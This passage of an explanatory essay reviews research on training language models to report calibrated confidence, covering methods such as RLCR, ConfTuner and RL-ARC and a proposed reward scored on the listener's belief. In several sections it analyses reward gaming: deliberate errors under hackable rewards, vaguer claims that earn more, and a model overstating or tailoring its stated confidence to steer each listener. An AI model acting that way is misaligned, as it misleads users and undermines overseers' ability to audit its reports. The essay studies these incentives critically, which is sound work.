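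A hackable reward makes failure possible but not certain. Reinforcement learning can strengthen the deliberate error only after the model produces it by chance, and nobody has yet worked out when that happens. I would not treat the cases without failure as evidence that the balance of the reward terms is unimportant, since the risk is so easy to avoid.

A safe reward also doesn't guarantee good accuracy. The equal-weights reward passes every test above, yet Tan and colleagues' model scored 33.1% on the easy DeepMath problems when trained with it, against 53.1% when trained on correctness alone. In theory, the model gains nothing from a deliberate error under this reward, so something else in the training must have gone wrong, perhaps because of the very large penalties for confident mistakes.

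### What RLCR achieved

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions. For each question, they removed none, one or both of the paragraphs containing the necessary facts. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of the answer's possible errors, and finally a confidence score between 0 and 1. They compared it with the untrained base model, a model trained only for correctness, and that correctness-trained model paired with a second 7B network trained to judge its answers. The right-hand columns show averages over six datasets not used in training, which cover trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

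| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only + classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The main result is that ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.03 at nearly the same accuracy. This comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because the correctness-only model never had to state a confidence during training and gave one only when the researchers appended a request for it. The classifier is a stronger baseline, but RLCR still outperforms it and uses one network instead of two.

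Most of the improvement in Brier score on HotpotQA, from 0.37 to 0.21, comes from lowering the general level of confidence to match accuracy, which a forecaster like B in the earlier example could do. A model with RLCR's accuracy that always stated 0.62 would score 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.236. The rest of the improvement is resolution, which comes from telling good answers from bad ones. An AUROC of 0.69 is a real advance on 0.50, but many wrong answers still get higher confidence than right ones.

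The analysis step helped less than the reward did. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the RLCR model to skip the analysis raised its ECE only from 0.03 to 0.09.

Calibration is worse on new tasks, with an average ECE of 0.21. On unfamiliar datasets, the model's confidences in conflicting answers sampled for the same question often added up to more than 1, although at most one answer could be right. The averages also include some lucky results. The correctness-only model looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, because it always stated 85% to 100% confidence and happened to get about 90% of the questions right.

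Results also vary by model. ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with the newer Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B did better on the unfamiliar datasets, with an ECE of 0.17. All of these models are small by 2026 standards, and the experiments in this section do not establish how the method behaves on the largest ones.

### Keeping the answer out of the reward

Another way to remove the incentive to give worse answers is to fix the answer before scoring starts. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini et al., 2025) lets the model answer first, treats that answer as part of the question, and then trains only the few tokens that state the model's confidence. Training never reinforces the choice of answer, so the log score is safe to use without a reward for correctness.

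Training Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with confidence stated on a scale from 0 to 10, reduced ECE from 0.35 to 0.02 and raised AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, matched the ECE of 0.02 but had a lower AUROC of 0.82. On medical exam questions, which the model had not trained on, ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.28 before, 0.29 after), though AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64. Other models gained less, with Qwen2.5-7B ending at an ECE of 0.13 on TriviaQA and Gemma-2-9B at 0.09.

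Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without reinforcement learning altogether. After the model has answered, their method reads off the probability that it gives to each possible confidence token from 0 to 100. If qᵢ is the probability of stating i%, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

The loss is the average Brier penalty the model would incur if it sampled its confidence level, i/100, from the probabilities it assigns to those levels. For a credence p, the expected loss equals p(1 − p) plus the average squared distance between i/100 and p. A model that reports 60% half the time and 80% the other half therefore has an expected loss 0.01 higher than one that always reports 70%. The loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the level nearest to p.

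After training on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on that dataset fell from 0.48 to 0.04, and its average ECE over five datasets, four of which it hadn't trained on, fell from 0.28 to 0.11. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42 on HotpotQA and stayed at 0.13 on grade-school mathematics. The training used percentages, but when Li and colleagues asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead, the trained models still separated right answers from wrong ones better than the alternatives did, so some of what they had learned evidently didn't depend on using numbers.

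A drawback of fixing the answer is that the model doesn't learn to reason and to judge its reasoning together. Damani and colleagues tested this approach by starting from their correctness-only model and applying the Brier reward only to the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was fairly low at 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suspect that the correctness-only model was a poor starting point, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

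### Changing the target

Later work changes what the confidence is compared with. In the most recent example, *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, October 2026), the model states one confidence in its answer, r, and another in its reasoning, which I call v. The reward is RLCR's minus a penalty of 0.4(r − v)² when the answer is right and 0.15v² when it is wrong. The penalty is meant to discourage high confidence in an answer that rests on doubtful reasoning.

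Training on mathematics with RL-ARC instead of RLCR lowered average ECE on six unfamiliar datasets from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B. RL-ARC also reduced accuracy less. Lee and Lee's accuracy results for RLCR are less favorable than those from the original RLCR experiments. With a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on mathematics was 59.5% after correctness-only training, 52.1% after RLCR and 56.7% after RL-ARC.

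The extra terms make the reward improper. At p = 0.7, for example, the best value of v is about 0.86 times r. With v set to that value, a small extra penalty on r remains, which lowers the best report to about 0.67. The best report is always below p, but by no more than about three percentage points, and a deliberate error still earns at most 0. This slight push towards lower confidence may be part of why the method works for models that tend to be overconfident on new tasks.

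A control experiment by Lee and Lee is a reason for some caution about the size of the gain. They randomly shuffled the Qwen2.5-7B model's stated confidences among the questions. This removed any link between a confidence and its answer, yet ECE on the unfamiliar datasets was 0.19, slightly better than RLCR's. The unshuffled confidences scored 0.16. AUROC was 0.54 for both methods, so on those tasks neither gave a user much help in deciding which answers to check. AUROC was higher with Qwen3-8B, rising from 0.66 to 0.69.

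In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's stated confidence with the share of correct answers among eight attempts at the same question. If six are correct, the target is 0.75 for all eight, including the two wrong ones. The absolute difference is a reasonable penalty for this kind of target, but not for a single outcome of 0 or 1. However, the confidence now describes the model's chance of answering the question correctly, and the reward doesn't encourage the model to give correct attempts higher confidence than wrong ones.

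That is enough for their purpose of deciding when a 7B model should pass a question to a 32B model. On unfamiliar mathematics, the pair cost 21.5% less than using the large model for every question and scored 1.7 percentage points lower. When the small model was trained on the Brier score instead, the pair cost 8.8% less and scored 0.8 points lower. Both pairs used the same confidence threshold, so the difference partly reflects how often each small model passed questions on.

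### Several answers, and longer texts

Many questions have more than one plausible answer, so *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to lists of answers. In one example, the model reads a patient's symptoms and proposes tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. The reward is the number of right answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. Each right answer adds 1, but its squared error is divided by three because the list has three answers, so the incentive to include a deliberately wrong answer is even weaker than in RLCR.

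On a medical dataset, lists of three diagnoses contained 0.77 correct ones on average, compared with 0.65 when an ordinary RLCR model answered three separate times. But the first diagnosis on the list was correct 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer.

Longer texts need a confidence for each claim. *LoVeC* (2026) attaches one to every sentence. According to Tan and colleagues, it uses a log-score reward that depends on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct. This brings the scoring rule closer to how people use chatbots, but it also lets the model choose which claims to make.

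A model can raise its expected reward by making vaguer claims. If its credence in "The bridge opened in the twentieth century" is 0.99, an honest report on that sentence earns −0.06 on average under the log score, against −0.61 for "The bridge opened in 1931". Adding a reward for correctness doesn't help, since under RLCR's formula the vague sentence would earn 0.98 and the precise one 0.49. Question-answering datasets prevent this by requiring a year. A judge who checks only whether each sentence is true would accept the vague answer, so training on long texts also needs some way to reward information.

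### What weakens the incentive in practice

All of these arguments concern the best report on average. Several ordinary features of training can pull a model away from it.

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found that GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a very common method for training reasoning models, induces overconfidence when outcomes involve chance. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses to the same question, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The division can undo the scoring rule.

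Suppose every response in a group says "1931", with reports scattered closely around r. If the answer is right, the Brier reward rises with the report at a rate of 2(1 − r). If it is wrong, the reward falls at a rate of 2r. Averaged over many such questions, the push on the report is

p × 2(1 − r) − (1 − p) × 2r = 2(p − r)

which moves r towards p and stops there. But the standard deviation of the rewards in each group is proportional to the same rates. After the division, right and wrong answers push equally hard, and the average push becomes proportional to

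p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The incentive no longer depends on the reported probability. Whenever p is above 0.5, it pushes the report up to 1, just as the linear rule does. The distortion is worst when the responses in a group are either all correct or all incorrect, as happens when the model keeps giving the same answer. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both leave out the division, which restores the original incentive.

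Reinforcement learning also needs sampled responses that vary in confidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3 models assigned to the token giving their final decision, which is different from stated confidence. They sampled 64 responses to each question before any training. The decision token's probability was above 0.99 in 95% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset, whether or not the decision was right, so there were hardly any doubtful responses for a reward to strengthen. The same problem could arise with stated confidence, since a model that never says 60% can't be rewarded for saying it. ConfTuner avoids this because its loss covers all 101 confidence levels at once, including those the model would almost never choose.

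Clipping deliberately trades some precision in the reports for a bounded reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that unbounded rewards can make training unstable, and Bani-Harouni and colleagues move reports of 0 and 1 slightly inwards before taking the logarithm. On a fine scale, this matters only at the extremes, where 0.999 and 0.9999 earn the same reward. It matters more on a coarse scale. If the scale has steps of 0.1 and a report of 1 counts as 0.999, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating 0.9 for every credence from about 0.86 to 0.98. A user who takes "9 out of 10" literally would then be somewhat misled.

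A scoring rule rewards a model for stating the probability that its answer will be marked correct, and the grading in these experiments is rather crude. Bani-Harouni and colleagues count a TriviaQA answer as right if its word overlap with the reference answer scores above 0.5. By this rule, "2 May 1931" passes with 0.67 when the reference is "1 May 1931", but "opened in 1931" fails with exactly 0.5 when the reference is "1931". Damani and colleagues found that grading errors in mathematics datasets could destabilize training, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which software can check almost perfectly. That is a sound choice for an experiment, but it leaves out most of the questions where people want to know how far to trust a model.

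### The number and the rest of the message

Every reward in this section compares the number stated in a response with the grade for its answer. None of them measures what a listener understands. Two responses that both say "1931" and state 0.7 earn the same reward, even if one gives a tentative explanation and the other a long and authoritative one. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone can raise a reader's belief in an answer, and RLCR's responses on HotpotQA averaged 249 tokens, against 92 for the correctness-only model. A user who reads a response that long may end up with a belief well above the stated 0.7.

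## Rewarding the accuracy of the listener's belief

A developer who cares what that user ends up believing can score the belief itself. After each response, the developer asks the listener how probable the answer seems, takes the reply as b, and applies a strictly proper scoring rule S to b and the truth. (In training, a simulated listener can stand in for the person.) This is the *belief-accuracy reward*. Because b = f(r), its expected value is

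p × S(f(r), 1) + (1 − p) × S(f(r), 0)

This is the formula for a scored report, with f(r) in place of r. A strictly proper rule gives its highest average when the probability it scores equals p, so the best report is one that makes f(r) = p. A face-value listener has f(r) = r. The two rewards are then identical, payment for payment, and honesty is optimal under both. With any other listener, the honest number is best only at credences where f(p) happens to equal p, or where no report could bring the belief any closer. Under the Brier score, the expected reward is

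−(f(r) − p)² − p(1 − p)

so what a report loses is the squared distance between p and the belief it produces. The distance between p and the report itself doesn't matter.

Training strengthens whichever reports led to accurate beliefs, so it can find the best report without anyone writing down f. Like the Brier score, this reward must be combined with a reward for correctness, because the model can also produce an accurate belief by giving an absurd answer that the user rejects.

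### Overstating to a sceptical listener

Suppose the listener discounts stated numbers, as in the opening example, but a little less heavily:

f(r) = 0.5 + 0.6(r − 0.5)

An honest report of 0.7 gives this listener a belief of 0.62. To induce a belief of 0.7, the model must report r = 0.5 + 0.2/0.6, or about 0.83.

| Credence | Belief after an honest report | Best report | Belief after the best report |
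|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.80 |

The last row shows the limit of the method, because no report can raise this listener's belief above 0.8. At p = 0.9, the model reports 1 and the belief is still 0.1 too low. Credences of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 all produce a report of 1, so anyone else who reads the reports can't tell these credences apart.

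A model that has learned this rule perfectly looks badly calibrated by the usual measures. Only 70% of the answers it labels 0.83 are right. Its reports have a high ECE even though the listener's beliefs have an ECE of zero for credences between 0.2 and 0.8.

If the listener over-reacts to reports, the best report is closer to 0.5 than the model's actual confidence. For example, if f(r) = 0.5 + 1.5(r − 0.5) over the middle of the scale, an honest report of 0.7 produces a belief of 0.8. The best report is then about 0.63, which produces a belief of 0.7.

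### One report for several listeners

Now let half the audience discount as before and the other half take numbers at face value. The average loss, leaving out the part no report can change, is

½(r − 0.7)² + ½(0.5 + 0.6(r − 0.5) − 0.7)²

Setting its slope to zero gives 1.36r = 1, so the best single report is about 0.735. That report isn't honest, because the AI's actual confidence is 0.7. Listeners who take it at face value end at 0.735 and those who discount it end at 0.64, so neither group ends at 0.7.

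With one listener, every strictly proper rule leads to the same report whenever some report can induce p. With two, the best report depends slightly on the rule, and under the log score it is about 0.731. The composition of the audience matters much more. A model trained only with discounting listeners would report 0.83 to everyone, and the half of the audience that takes reports at face value would believe it.

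Whenever a model can recognize its listener, the reward favours tailoring the report to that listener, so it would say 0.7 to one user and 0.83 to the other. If the two users compared notes, they would find that the model had given them different numbers for the same answer, even though its credence was the same.

### Listeners with evidence of their own

So far, the ideal belief has been the model's credence, but that is right only when the listener has no evidence to add. Suppose the user half remembers a date carved on the bridge, and that this memory is twice as probable if 1931 is correct as if it is not. Suppose also that the answer was as likely to be right as wrong before either party had any evidence. The model's evidence gives odds of 7 to 3 and the user's gives 2 to 1. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds multiply to 14 to 3, a probability of 14/17, or about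 0.82.

The accurate belief here is 0.82, because the model's credence of 0.7 leaves out the user's memory. If the memory had pointed the other way with the same strength, the accurate belief would have been 7/13, or about 0.54. When such memories point the right way two-thirds of the time, the pooled belief averages exactly 0.7 over the two cases. Its expected Brier loss is 0.19, compared with 0.21 for a user who ignores the memory and adopts the model's number.

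A reward should therefore score b against the truth. Rewarding closeness between b and p would penalize cases where the listener's own knowledge moves b away from p. If the listener pools the evidence correctly, the honest report is also optimal, because it produces the accurate belief whichever way the listener's own evidence points.

Real listeners don't reliably combine a model's report with their own knowledge correctly. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that giving professional radiologists AI predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Under a belief-accuracy reward, a model scores higher by overstating its confidence when listeners give its report too little weight, but it can score higher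 by understating its confidence when they assume independence. If the user's memory of the bridge comes from the same web page that the model read, the accurate belief is 0.7, but a user who counts the page twice reaches 0.82. To bring that user to 0.7, the model would have to report about 0.54.

### What people believe after reading an answer

Measurements of f in real people are incomplete and somewhat inconsistent. Steyvers and colleagues come closest to measuring what this reward would score. In their study, 122 participants read the models' default explanations, and another 179 read explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence at three lengths. Each participant judged 40 answers. The researchers also estimated the effect of always matching the wording to the model's internal probability, by keeping only the judgements where the two matched.

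| Model | Measure | Model's own probability | Belief, default explanation | Belief, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | ECE | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GPT-3.5 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM2 | ECE | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| PaLM2 | AUROC | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | ECE | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | AUROC | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

With GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, people's errors after default explanations were mostly overconfidence, so a model rewarded for the accuracy of their beliefs would learn to hedge more. Because longer explanations raise belief, it would also learn to shorten its explanations when readers would otherwise believe too much and pad them when readers would believe too little. The extra length did not help readers tell correct answers from incorrect ones (their beliefs had an AUROC of 0.54 after long explanations and 0.57 after a bare statement of confidence).

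The participants had little knowledge of their own to add to the model's answers. When they overrode a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Their own knowledge therefore had little effect on the comparison between their beliefs and the model's confidence, though experts' knowledge would have more. More accurate beliefs also didn't lead to better answers, because participants could better tell which answers were doubtful but didn't know the right ones.

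Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, estimated a complete response function. Their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous along with its confidence in per cent, and judged whether the AI was right. There was no explanation to read. The colours were in fact equally numerous, so the confidence was the only clue. The researchers fitted a straight line in log-odds, where the log-odds of x is ln(x/(1 − x)). At the start of the experiment, the line for the average participant was

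log-odds of belief = 0.60 + 0.69 × log-odds of stated confidence

The table below follows from that line.

| Probability | Belief after hearing it | Report needed to induce it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

These listeners' belief was higher than the stated confidence, except near the top of the scale. To leave them with a belief of 0.7, a model should state 0.59, whereas it had to state 0.83 for the sceptical listener in the earlier example. The curve is estimated from yes-or-no judgements, and individuals varied a great deal around it, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But it does show that compensating for how listeners interpret stated confidence doesn't always require a model to overstate it.

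A much larger experiment found that stated confidence hardly affected how accurate people thought an answer was. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed each of 5,151 American AI users a single screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Most versions showed high or low confidence through a label, a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase about how far sources agree. On a five-point scale of perceived accuracy, high-confidence answers scored 3.77 and low-confidence answers 3.62. Whether the answer was correct made about the same small difference.

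To estimate roughly how such listeners would affect the reward, suppose we treat the five-point scale as a probability scale from 0 to 1, and all the signs as if they were the percentages. Moving the report from 0 to 1 would then raise belief only from about 0.63 to 0.70, so a model should report 1 if its credence is above 0.70 and 0 if it is below 0.63. When listeners barely respond, the best reports therefore become all-or-nothing, much as they do under the linear rule. The conversion is crude, and people who ask a chatbot their own question may be more attentive than people looking at a screenshot.

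The response also depends on what the listener believed beforehand. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people estimate the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, see an AI's verdict ("more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21"), and revise their estimate. Across 60,252 pairs of estimates, people moved towards the verdict by an average of 7 percentage points. Those who already strongly agreed with the verdict hardly moved, and those who had been confident of the opposite moved most. The researchers estimated that an "over 21" verdict had no effect once the initial belief was above 0.62. This pattern is close to the reverse of what a simple Bayesian model predicts, because under Bayes' rule a verdict of fixed reliability should move people in the middle of the scale more than people near its ends.

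*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found the opposite tendency, in a small sample and for a different decision. When participants' first answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's, those least confident in their own answer switched 82% of the time, and those most confident switched 36% of the time. Both results can hold, because a confident person may lower a belief a lot and still keep the same answer. In either case, b varies between listeners for a given r, and a reward that averages over listeners hides this variation.

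In several experiments, signs of uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI but did not help them rely on it in the right cases. The review of earlier work in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reports that hedging lowered people's acceptance of answers without making people more accurate. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more often but no better at spotting its errors. The matched wording in Steyvers and colleagues' data did better, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.10, probably because its hedges followed the model's internal probability. A hedge on every answer lowers belief in right and wrong answers alike, which can improve calibration but adds no resolution, and a belief-accuracy reward depends on both.

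### How people read probability words

Most of the older research measures what people think a speaker means by words such as "likely". This is only the first part of f, because a listener may understand a speaker and still not believe them.

People interpret verbal probabilities very differently. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites findings that people use and understand "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, averaging 42%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, covers 24 studies in which participants gave numbers for such terms. "Rare" averaged 10% and "very likely" 84%, with large differences between and within studies. Professionals disagree too. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less,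 perhaps because an avalanche risk of 10% is already high.

People also understand the same word as a higher probability when the event is common and, among equally common events, when its consequences are severe. A model that learned its wording from trivia questions would therefore use the wrong f when describing a drug's side effects. The reward would favour a weaker word for a severe side effect than for an equally probable mild one.

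*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* adds that each person tends to interpret a given probability word fairly consistently, although some studies dispute this. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%. Probability words therefore normally reach a mixed audience, whose members interpret them differently, and no single word can suit everyone.

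In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 participants read sentences from American intelligence reports and stated what probability the writer meant. For "likely", the average answer was 73%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If each listener adopts their own reading as their belief and the speaker's credence is 0.7, the average extra Brier loss is 0.03² + 0.13², or about 0.018. A listener who takes reports at face value suffers about the same loss when a model with a credence of 0.7 says 0.83. Nearly all of the loss from "likely" comes from the spread of readings, so a word with the same spread and an average reading of exactly 0.7 would only reduce it to about 0.017.

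### Which way training would push

Each of these distortions has a corresponding best response under the belief-accuracy reward.

| What listeners do | What the reward favours |
|---|---|
| Give AI predictions too little weight | Overstating |
| Hear 50% and believe 65% | Understating, except near the top |
| Believe longer explanations more | Adjusting length until belief is right |
| Take "almost certainly" as weaker than the speaker intends | Stronger words than the official definitions allow |
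| Hardly react to stated confidence | Saying 0 or 1 |

I wouldn't predict that this reward makes models generally more or less confident, because its net effect on confidence depends on who the listeners are and what else the response contains. It favours whatever corrects the beliefs of the listeners in the training set.

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) is an early demonstration with real people. Participants made yes-or-no judgements of four kinds, such as whether a comment was sarcastic or which of two periods a painting came from. They answered on a sliding scale, saw advice with a confidence level, and could then revise their answers. The "AI" advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and it was roughly calibrated. Participants changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers fitted a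 model of these responses, which amounts to estimating f, and then looked for the way of restating the advice that gave people's final answers the best log score.

The best restatement was overconfident. It jumped at the midpoint, so advice only slightly more likely to be right than wrong was presented as fairly certain. New participants who saw this version did better than those who saw the calibrated one. In a British group, accuracy improved by 8.5 percentage points more on paintings and 1.7 points more on photographs of cities. The advice was right about 90% of the time on those tasks, so people who followed it more closely gained. In the American tests, the gains were smaller on the two tasks where the advice was less accurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead the user and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

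Steyvers and colleagues' data contain a milder case. They matched wording to confidence using the cut-offs that gave the best mix of calibration and resolution in people's beliefs. For GPT-4o, these cut-offs had it say "I am sure" whenever its internal probability was above 0.60. That wording was partly justified because GPT-4o was somewhat underconfident on these questions. Other cut-offs worked nearly as well.

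Another problem for a compensating model is that its listeners learn. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, participants found out after each trial whether the AI had been right. Over 50 trials, participants with an overconfident AI raised the accuracy of their judgements from 55% to 87%, and the share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. Vodrahalli and colleagues assumed that listeners don't change, so the correction that helped their participants might stop helping after a week of use.

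At the far end of this process is a Bayesian listener who knows exactly how the model tends to report. If the model always reports 0.83 when its credence is 0.7, this listener infers 0.7. The listener can also decode any other code that gives each credence its own report, even one in which 0.1 means 0.9. The belief-accuracy reward is equally high under all of these codes, so it doesn't favour the honest one. People are less flexible than this listener. When Li and Steyvers reversed the scale, so that high confidence meant a probable error, 44% of participants still hadn't learned to use it by the end, compared with under 15% in each of the other conditions.

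A listener who partly learns how the model inflates its reports can end up with a less accurate belief than one who learns nothing. Suppose the sceptical listener works out that 0.83 stands for 0.7 but still distrusts the model somewhat and applies the old discount to 0.7. The belief falls back to 0.62. To raise it to 0.7 a second time, the model would have to report about 1.06, but a probability can't exceed 1. This result is calculated rather than observed, and most users never get the immediate feedback that Li and Steyvers's participants learned from.

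### Meaning and misstatement

The case for scoring the listener's belief is strongest when a model expresses its confidence in words. The probability that "likely" conveys depends entirely on how people use and understand the word. If a model's listeners take it to mean 0.73 and the model's credence is 0.73, the model has reported its credence accurately. A developer who instead scores "likely" as 0.65 is scoring the model against an imagined listener rather than its real ones. Li and colleagues, whose ConfTuner loss scores confidence tokens, acknowledge a version of this difficulty when they write that scoring-rule theory doesn't apply directly to a model that outputs text, because the goal is for the meaning of the text to match the probability. Their method still works because it trains the model on percentages, whose meaning they take for granted.

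The argument is weaker for percentages. "83%" means that the answer should be right 83 times in 100, and anyone can check this over many reports, however they tend to interpret such figures. In practice, people don't all read percentages this way. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about confidence figures. Some took them as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely it followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Several switched between readings during a single interview. These misunderstandings are a much stronger reason to explain the number, as Warren and colleagues recommend, than to change it.

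The main objection to the reward is that it depends only on the user's final belief, not on how the response produced it. Take the sceptical user again, who stays at 0.62 after an honest report of 0.7. The model could raise this belief to 0.7 by saying 0.83, by adding a paragraph of irrelevant history, or by explaining the basis for its 0.7. All three responses earn the same reward, but the explanation gives the user something to check and weigh against other evidence, while the irrelevant paragraph works only until the user notices that it is irrelevant.

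Giving evidence can raise the average score in two ways. A model that looks something up improves its own credence, and a user who sees good evidence can sometimes catch an error that the model missed. But the reward favors evidence only where it makes beliefs more accurate than a cue would. Once the model has its credence, a cue that tracks it closely scores as well as a reason. For example, the model could signal its credence by giving long answers when p is high and short ones when p is low. Pushing the listener's belief above p does lose points, and in this respect the reward is much safer than one that simply rewards belief, action or approval.

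The other objection is that a model with a credence of 0.7 that says "I am 83% sure" has said something false about its own state, even if the user ends up better informed. The defender replies that an honest 0.7 would have left this user at 0.62, which is also a failure to communicate. But text gets copied and programs read confidence scores, so the report can reach others. A colleague who takes the number at face value would learn the model's actual credence from 0.7 but be misled by 0.83. The adjustment is also hard to audit, because someone who finds that answers reported at 0.83 are right 70% of the time can't tell whether the model is compensating for its listeners or is overconfident.

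### A public table of words

A developer can let a model express confidence in words and still score them directly, by publishing a table that assigns each word a probability or a range. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models such a table, with ten phrases that each cover a tenth of the scale. "Likely" is 0.6 to 0.7 and "highly likely" is 0.8 to 0.9. If the Brier score treats each phrase as the middle of its range, the best phrase is the one whose middle is nearest to p, and rounding worsens the expected score by at most 0.05², or 0.0025. Because the score doesn't depend on a listener's belief, the model can't improve it through length or tone.

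When words cover ranges of unequal width, a model can score better by choosing a word whose range doesn't contain its credence. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reproduces the scale of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), in which "likely" covers 66% to 90% and "very likely" covers 90% to 95%. If the listener takes each word to mean the middle of its range, 0.78 or 0.925, a model with a credence of 0.87 would score better by saying "very likely", although its credence lies within the range for "likely". The developer can solve this by using the bets from Schervish's representation and placing them only at the boundaries between words. The best word is then always the one whose range contains the model's credence.

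So the scoring itself is sound, but it is less clear which table to use. "Likely" means 66% to 90% for EFSA, 66% to 100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), 60% to 90% for NATO, and 55% to 80% in the American intelligence standard that Wintle and colleagues tested. A credence of 0.62 is "likely" under only the last two. One solution is to take the numbers from ordinary readers. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) bases its hedges on a meta-analysis of how people understand 35 expressions, and *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) averages several older studies to build a human benchmark. A table made this way is itself a listener response function, averaged over past readers and then held fixed. Using it accepts that listeners determine what words mean, but stops the model from optimizing for the reactions of any particular listener.

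Readers may still not use the table. Wintle and colleagues tested this by asking participants for the lowest and highest probability for each phrase, then measuring how far this range overlapped with the official one.

| How readers could see the official numbers | Average overlap | Best estimates within the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 64% |
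| On hovering over the phrase | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the phrase | 66% | 82% |

Only 47% of the people with the link opened the table, and they did so for about two of their eight sentences. Even among them, the overlap was 44%. An earlier study of IPCC reports, which Wintle and colleagues extended, found that people clicked the link one time in eight. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* likewise concludes that making the IPCC's table available helped only slightly.

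Readers still took the extreme phrases too moderately, giving "almost certainly" a lower probability than the standard does and "almost no chance" a higher one. They took "likely" and "unlikely" too strongly, even with the numbers in brackets. A model that followed the table would therefore leave these readers somewhat wrong in predictable ways, and a belief-accuracy reward would train it to depart from the table to correct these errors.

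The public table thus answers the objection about honesty better than the one about understanding. It gives the model a standard that anyone can check, but most readers end up with roughly the beliefs they would have had without it. Only adding the range in brackets, as in "likely (55–80%)", made a large difference, and there the numbers convey most of the meaning.

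## Training experiments with simulated listeners

A public table of words changes readers' beliefs only a little, so a developer who wants those beliefs to be accurate has to score them directly. Training needs tens of thousands of scored responses, too many to show people one at a time, so in 2024 two groups of researchers had a second language model read each response in place of a person.

### Linguistic calibration

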